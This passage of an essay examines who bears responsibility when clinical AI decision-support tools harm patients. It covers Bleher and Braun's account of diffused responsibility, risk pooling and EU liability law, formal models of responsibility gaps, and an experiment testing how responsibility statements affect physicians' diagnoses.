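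Shared responsibility also requires developers to accept a share. The people who built the digital tumor board were researchers, and researchers may have moved on by the time a hospital uses a successor to their prototype. In *Publication on Responsibility in Healthcare AI*, Willem, Buyx and Müller (2025) announced a study, "Suspended responsibility", of how researchers think about responsibility as their work moves from the laboratory into practice. Its subtitle refers to "the trouble with integrating researchers into shared-responsibility models". Bleher and Braun include developers among the people who should take part, but do not say how long a developer remains responsible after handing over the software.

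Pozzi and Santoni de Sio add that superficial participation can backfire and allow subtle forms of exploitation. A company might ask breast cancer patients for hours of unpaid advice, change nothing, and then advertise its system as designed with patients. A hospital could guard against this by asking for a record of what patients requested and how the developers responded.

### Fault management

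Bleher and Braun expect errors however careful the preparation. They want clear standards of liability, codes of conduct and a working complaints procedure. They also want "spaces" where patients can find out what caused the harm, pursue claims and have their suffering recognized, where clinicians can get support, and where people can forgive mistakes. They say hospitals should consider how far to allow clinicians to make mistakes of their own, especially when they decline to use a system or operate it incorrectly.

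For the patient harmed by surgery, this could mean a meeting at which the surgeon explains what happened and apologizes. But the meeting is also supposed to help settle liability, and a candid apology might help the patient's lawyer. Unless the hospital or the law protects what people say there, the surgeon has a good reason to say little. Bleher and Braun do not discuss this conflict.

Bleher and Braun mention "risk pooling" as a way to share the costs, an idea they take from Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham's 2020 article on negligence law in England and Wales. Smith and Fotheringham expected clinicians to carry most of the liability when a faulty output reached a patient, and thought this unfair. They proposed that clinicians and software companies share the risk through insurance, which could compensate an injured patient quickly without a negligence claim. *Artificial intelligence in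 clinical decision-making* (2023) similarly argues that software companies should accept their share of moral responsibility alongside clinicians and clinical institutions, and help pay if something goes wrong. The aim would be to compensate the patient and prevent further harm, not to find one person to censure.

Risk pooling suits opaque systems because the insurer can pay without first finding out why the network gave a particular score. Contributions are harder to set. Bleher and Braun want the parties to share costs according to the degree of risk. If every company paid the same, one that ignored a skew in its data would pay no more than a careful competitor. Basing contributions on each party's record requires somebody to measure how often each system errs. Such statistics are enough for an insurer, which needs only the average, although Matthias dismissed them. The monitoring that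 Bleher and Braun propose could therefore supply the error rates their compensation scheme requires, although they do not make this connection.

### Whom a harmed patient can claim against in Europe

European legislators chose to adapt liability rules rather than create a pool. In September 2022, eight months after Bleher and Braun's paper, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. The directive would have made it easier to sue someone whose fault led to harm through an AI system, partly by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

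The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient injured by defective software can claim against the manufacturer without proving fault. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. A hospital that substantially modifies the software outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

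The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules partly address the focus groups' worry about the burden of proof.

The directive fits the case of the skewed data well, because the manufacturer may have to pay even if everyone did their job properly. The manufacturer has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it. The surgery case is less promising for the patient, because the manufacturer could reply that it had left the assessment of her heart to the clinician and that the software did what it was meant to do. She would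 then have to claim against the hospital or the physician under national law, and would generally need to show a breach of duty.

The AI Act, the EU's general regulation on artificial intelligence, gives the patient no separate claim for compensation. Omeljančiuk and colleagues explain that it places most duties on the provider of a high-risk system, including duties about data, accuracy and documentation. The deployer, usually the hospital, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. In practice this is often the clinician, who then answers for overseeing a system that she cannot verify independently and that the hospital often cannot verify either.

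These duties could still help a patient indirectly, because under the new Product Liability Directive a court must presume a defect if she shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm she suffered. But the duties for medical systems will apply later than planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and under the European Commission's timetable the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, and a commercial version of the digital tumor board would probably count as one. For almost 20 months, then, a patient could use the new liability rules but could not yet point to a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties, though she could still rely on existing medical device law.

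### Who would do the work and pay for it

Bleher and Braun give hospitals more guidance on what to discuss than on whom to put in charge. Ziethmann, Elia and colleagues (2025) are more specific in *Clinical Decision Support Systems at the Intersection of Technology and Ethics*. They listed the duties that the German Medical Association's Central Ethics Commission had assigned in a 2021 statement. Physicians, for instance, had to check whether recommendations were plausible, and institutions had to choose systems and train staff. The commission had named nobody to maintain and protect the systems, or to audit the use of data. Ziethmann and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should maintain the systems and give physicians a way to report their experiences. They add that "manufacturer" is too broad, because different people collect the data, train the model, test it and build the software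 around it.

Bleher and Braun leave many practical details of their proposals open. They do not say who would review the digital tumor board's results, how often, or what error rate should make a hospital stop using it. They also do not say who would run or pay for the advice service. Risk pooling covers compensation, but not the cost of monitoring or of the time patients and clinicians spend participating.

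The hospital is the obvious choice for much of this work because it chooses the system, sees the results across many patients and already handles complaints. But a small hospital may have too few patients to detect a skew that affects one woman in fifty, and no one on staff who could audit a neural network. Hospitals could pool their data, or the manufacturer could fund independent audits and include the cost in the price. Bleher and Braun's framework allows either arrangement. They have good reasons not to prescribe the same division of tasks for every clinic, but they could have required each clinic to name the people responsible for these tasks before it starts using the system.

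## How the idea has been cited, challenged and tested, 2022 to 2026

In May 2026 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 108 works that cite "Diffused responsibility". Some authors cite it for little more than the phrase. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) and *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) each cite it once, as an example of how ethicists study diffusion. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), published after that count, cites "Diffused responsibility" for the responsibility gap and an article by the philosopher John Danaher for diffusion.

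None of the three papers takes up Bleher and Braun's suggestion that diffusion can allow a fairer arrangement. Jiang and Naumov come close to rejecting it. They grant that diffusion may look like a blessing because there are more people to blame, but they say it often leads to a "circle of blame" in which each party points to another. Three papers are a small sample, and others may engage with the argument more closely. Two of the clearest alternatives to Bleher and Braun's argument come from philosophers who do not cite their paper.

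### Taking on responsibility without blame

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, argue that opaque medical AI does create responsibility gaps. In their main case, a radiologist suspects that a tumor is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumor is malignant and the patient dies. He resembles the clinician in the surgery case who had doubts but followed a system that had always been right. Bleher and Braun did not say whether it would be fair to blame only that clinician, but Lang and colleagues say it would not. In their view, the radiologist answers for anything he neglected, but some of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

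Lang and colleagues consider two ways to deny this. The first is to say that nobody is wronged when a system errs if it meets an accepted standard, such as a correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time. Sparrow and Hatherley argue this way when they compare such a system to a drug that fails. Lang and colleagues reply that this assumes the accepted standard is morally good enough. That is a fair point about a standard nobody has examined, but if a hospital has shown that its patients do better with the system, Lang and colleagues need to explain what more the hospital should have done. The second way is to trace the harm back to whoever delegated the task. They answer that the radiologist weighed his own judgment against the system's rather than simply handing over the decision, and that in real hospitals many other people contribute too.

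They distinguish four gaps, each a task that people ought to carry out but that an opaque system may make impossible:

- anticipating where the system will err, and preventing the harm
- explaining to patients how it reached its recommendation
- accounting for harm afterwards, including through compensation
- correcting the system so that the same error does not happen again

Lang and colleagues want developers and their companies to take on the first and last of these tasks, and hospitals and clinicians to take on explanation and accounting for harm. They do not think any of these parties is strictly to blame. Instead they use the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", a situation in which a person must either do something especially praiseworthy or do something wrong for which nobody could blame them. They think refusing responsibility is wrong because everyone involved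 chose an opaque system knowing it would make errors nobody could explain.

That reason fits poorly with the claim that nobody is to blame. Lang and colleagues themselves call the resulting ignorance culpable, although they add that a hospital without the system would be culpably ignorant in another way, because it would expose patients to human error and bias. Volunteering also has limits. If nobody can find out why a network misread a scan, a company that accepts responsibility for correcting it can't either, though it can retrain the network on the error and check whether accuracy improves.

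Lang and colleagues disagree with Bleher and Braun mainly about where responsibility gaps come from. Lang and colleagues think an opaque system produces gaps even in a well-run hospital, and people then have to fill them. Bleher and Braun think good management can prevent them. They also refuse to divide the tasks in advance, whereas Lang and colleagues propose one division for black-box healthcare AI in general. A hospital that promised beforehand to explain errors and compensate patients would partly satisfy both sides. But patients are better off with an enforceable promise than a voluntary one, which favors the liability standards that Bleher and Braun want.

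### Too many people who must answer

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people, not a gap in responsibility. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, meaning that others can properly ask a person to explain and justify what they did. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

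Kiener's example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for him to call this bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he took every care. Kiener explains this obligation using the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize. The driver had an obligation to guard against accidents, and now that one has happened, answering for it is part of the next best thing he can do.

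Kiener argues that people are no less answerable for a harm when more of them are involved. If two assassins each fire a fatal bullet at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the death, though neither is solely responsible. If it takes both bullets to kill, they may be responsible to different degrees, but both must still answer for the death. Kiener makes an exception for an engineer whose faulty backup system would have caused a crash if something else had not caused it first, because the backup did not contribute to the crash.

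In the surgery case, the developers who left heart disease out of the inputs, the hospital that installed the system and the clinician who followed it would all be answerable. The data subjects had no obligation to guard against bad recommendations, so Kiener's condition gives no reason to include them. The condition improves on Bleher and Braun's list of candidates, which has no test for who belongs on it.

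Kiener's idea of abundance resembles diffusion, but the two views differ about what bad management can do. Bleher and Braun think it can turn a spread of possible attributions into a responsibility gap. On Kiener's view, the developers, the hospital and the clinician are all answerable however badly the hospital is managed, and bad management can only keep the patient from getting answers. He thinks this is a serious problem in itself, because a victim cannot in practice call everyone to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people can volunteer to take responsibility. By doing so, they give others permission to hold them answerable, so singling them out is no longer unjust.

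Matthias could reply that his complaint was about blame, and that people can be answerable without being blameworthy. Kiener accepts this, but thinks a fair system of answerability would leave no further need for blame unless an inquiry found a fault. He challenges believers in the gap to say what else is missing. Compensation could be missing, since a dozen people might each sincerely tell the patient they did their best without any of them owing her money. Kiener's account does help with the skewed-data case, because it gives a reason why the hospital owes the patient an explanation even though everyone did their part.

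### Responsibility as the power to prevent

Philosophers on both sides of this debate rely on cases and intuitions. Naumov and Tao give exact definitions and prove what follows from them. They represent a decision as a tree in which one agent chooses at each fork and each path ends in an outcome. For an agent a and a set of outcomes S, they work backwards to find the points from which a can guarantee an outcome in S:

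1. An endpoint counts if its outcome is in S.
2. A fork where a chooses counts if at least one branch leads to a point that counts.
3. A fork where someone else chooses counts only if every branch does.

An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, the agent could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused when at least two agents are responsible at the same endpoint. Suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure.

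The definition rests on the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Naumov and Tao take this principle from Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in 1969 to attack it. He imagined someone who acts freely while a neuroscientist stands ready to force the same act if necessary. That person could not have done otherwise but still seems responsible.

Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator if the agent can guarantee any of the possible outcomes from the start. They prove that a two-agent arrangement without diffusion must have a dictator. With more agents, it must be an "elected dictatorship", in which every path reaches a point where one agent can choose any outcome. To see why, suppose a hospital can either choose radiotherapy itself or let a physician choose between surgery and drugs. If the physician chooses surgery, both are responsible for it, because the physician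 could have chosen drugs and the hospital could have chosen radiotherapy. Avoiding such shared responsibility everywhere requires that nobody can exclude an outcome before the last person chooses, so earlier choices can only settle who that person will be.

The theorems assume that agents act one at a time, that each knows all earlier choices, and that nothing happens by chance. Naumov and Tao point out that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids both diffusion and dictatorship, because the voters choose at the same time. But if five members of a tumor board voted this way, no member could have guaranteed a different result, so by the same definition nobody would be responsible for any of the board's decisions.

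#### Two clinical examples

In the first example, a hospital can switch a decision tool on or leave it off. If the tool is on, it gives bad advice, which a clinician can reject or follow. The patient is harmed only if the hospital switches the tool on and the clinician follows the advice. If that happens, both are responsible because each could have guaranteed her safety by choosing differently, so responsibility is diffused. Jiang and Naumov give a case with the same structure, in which the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it.

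The hospital could remove this diffusion of responsibility by forcing clinicians to follow the tool or by giving up its own power to switch the tool off. Either change would leave only one party responsible, but the patient would lose a safeguard. This supports Bleher and Braun's view that hospitals should manage diffusion, because some of it is unavoidable when several parties have a real say, and it may even protect patients.

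In the second example, a vendor knows of a flaw in the tool, and the patient is safe only if the vendor discloses it and the clinician acts on the warning. The vendor stays silent and the patient is harmed. The clinician could do nothing about an undisclosed flaw. The vendor could have disclosed it but could not have guaranteed the patient's safety, because the clinician might have ignored the warning. Neither is responsible, so there is a responsibility gap without diffusion.

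If the vendor had disclosed the flaw and the clinician had ignored it, the clinician alone would have been responsible. So no harmful outcome in this example has two responsible agents. If both do their part, they share credit for the safe outcome, which Naumov and Tao also count as diffusion, but Jiang and Naumov count only bad outcomes. The example has the same structure as Jiang and Naumov's case of a prisoner who escapes execution only if a clemency board and then a governor both support the petition. If the board refuses, neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed the prisoner's life.

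On these definitions, the claim that gaps are products of mismanaged diffusion does not hold in general. The gap in the second example arises because too few people can protect the patient. Bleher and Braun can reply that they mean something wider by diffusion, since an investigator would certainly consider both the vendor and the clinician. They can also say that somebody managed things badly by letting the patient's safety depend on the vendor's honesty. If the hospital could test the tool whenever the vendor stayed silent, and the test was certain to catch the flaw, a hospital that skipped the test would alone be responsible for the harm, and the gap would close. "Mismanaged division of tasks" would therefore describe the source of this gap better than "mismanaged diffusion".

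The vendor would still not be responsible in that version, even though it hid a known flaw, which is a good reason not to read the definition as an account of blame. Jiang and Naumov mention another notion, under which agents are responsible for what their actions made certain. In the version without a hospital test, the vendor's silence made the harm certain, so the vendor is responsible under this notion, which is the more natural verdict.

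The assumptions also fit medicine badly. The clinician in the first example may have had no way to tell that the advice was bad, and Matthias would excuse her for that reason. Physicians can also rarely guarantee that a patient will be safe, because almost every treatment carries some risk. If the model included chance and still required a guarantee, hardly anyone would be responsible for a complication.

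Jiang and Naumov also show that the order in which people act can affect who is responsible. In their example, three dancers, Ann, Bob and Charles, are disqualified unless a man and a woman wear matching costumes. If they all choose costumes at the same time and fail to match, nobody could have guaranteed success. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both men are responsible for a failure. If she chooses last, she alone is responsible. A hospital could likewise give the final check to someone who sees everything the others have done.

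Checking that an arrangement works is hard in general. For agents who each act once in a fixed order, Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete and checking for gaps is Π₃-complete, so an efficient method for all large cases is very unlikely for either problem. Checking that an arrangement is free of both is only Π₂-complete, and with a handful of parties one can do it by hand, as above.

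### An experiment with physicians

Liu and Wu tested whether telling physicians how they share responsibility changes their diagnoses. Between December 2025 and January 2026 they randomized 105 licensed physicians on a Chinese online platform to four groups. They excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. Each physician was given ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They could revise their diagnosis if the two differed.

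Three groups first read a statement about how physicians and AI developers divide responsibility, and saw further prompts as they worked. One group's statement made the physician fully responsible, and another's divided responsibility equally. The third group, called "dynamic", saw reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had no such statement. The calibration score measures the distance between confidence and correctness, so lower is better.

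| Group | Final accuracy | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic prompts | 0.717 | 0.040 |
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full physician responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal sharing | 0.496 | 0.383 |

The dynamic group was more accurate (P=.004) and better calibrated (P=.003) than the control group. Equal sharing made calibration significantly worse (P<.001). The evidence that it also lowered accuracy is only suggestive (P=.07), and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 20 percentage points to a gain of about one.

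Giving physicians full responsibility made almost no difference to their accuracy in Liu and Wu's study, but with 24 physicians in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Leaving responsibility with the clinician is a common position in the literature. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found 13 papers that take it, and two that point out that vendors, developers and others increasingly influence the decision.

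The result for equal sharing is consistent with physicians becoming less careful when they share responsibility. But Liu and Wu did not measure diffusion of responsibility or how responsible anyone felt, and they offer diffusion only as a plausible explanation. The secondary results complicate that explanation, because both the equal-sharing and the dynamic groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, and both were less inclined to take all the credit. Since the groups had started with similar accuracy, they probably differed in which diagnoses they changed. The dynamic prompts may also have worked simply as instructions to look again, whatever they conveyed about responsibility.

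The experiment is more relevant to Bleher and Braun's discussion of the bystander effect than to their discussion of the responsibility gap. It shows how physicians respond to a statement about responsibility in a simulation where no patient could be harmed and nobody could sue. It gives some support to their refusal to set one division of responsibility for every case, since stating a fixed division worked no better than making no statement.

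A hospital that copied the dynamic prompts would also need to have physicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The prompts would still not protect against mistakes that the physician and the AI share, because physicians who agreed with the AI went straight to the next case without being prompted to look again.
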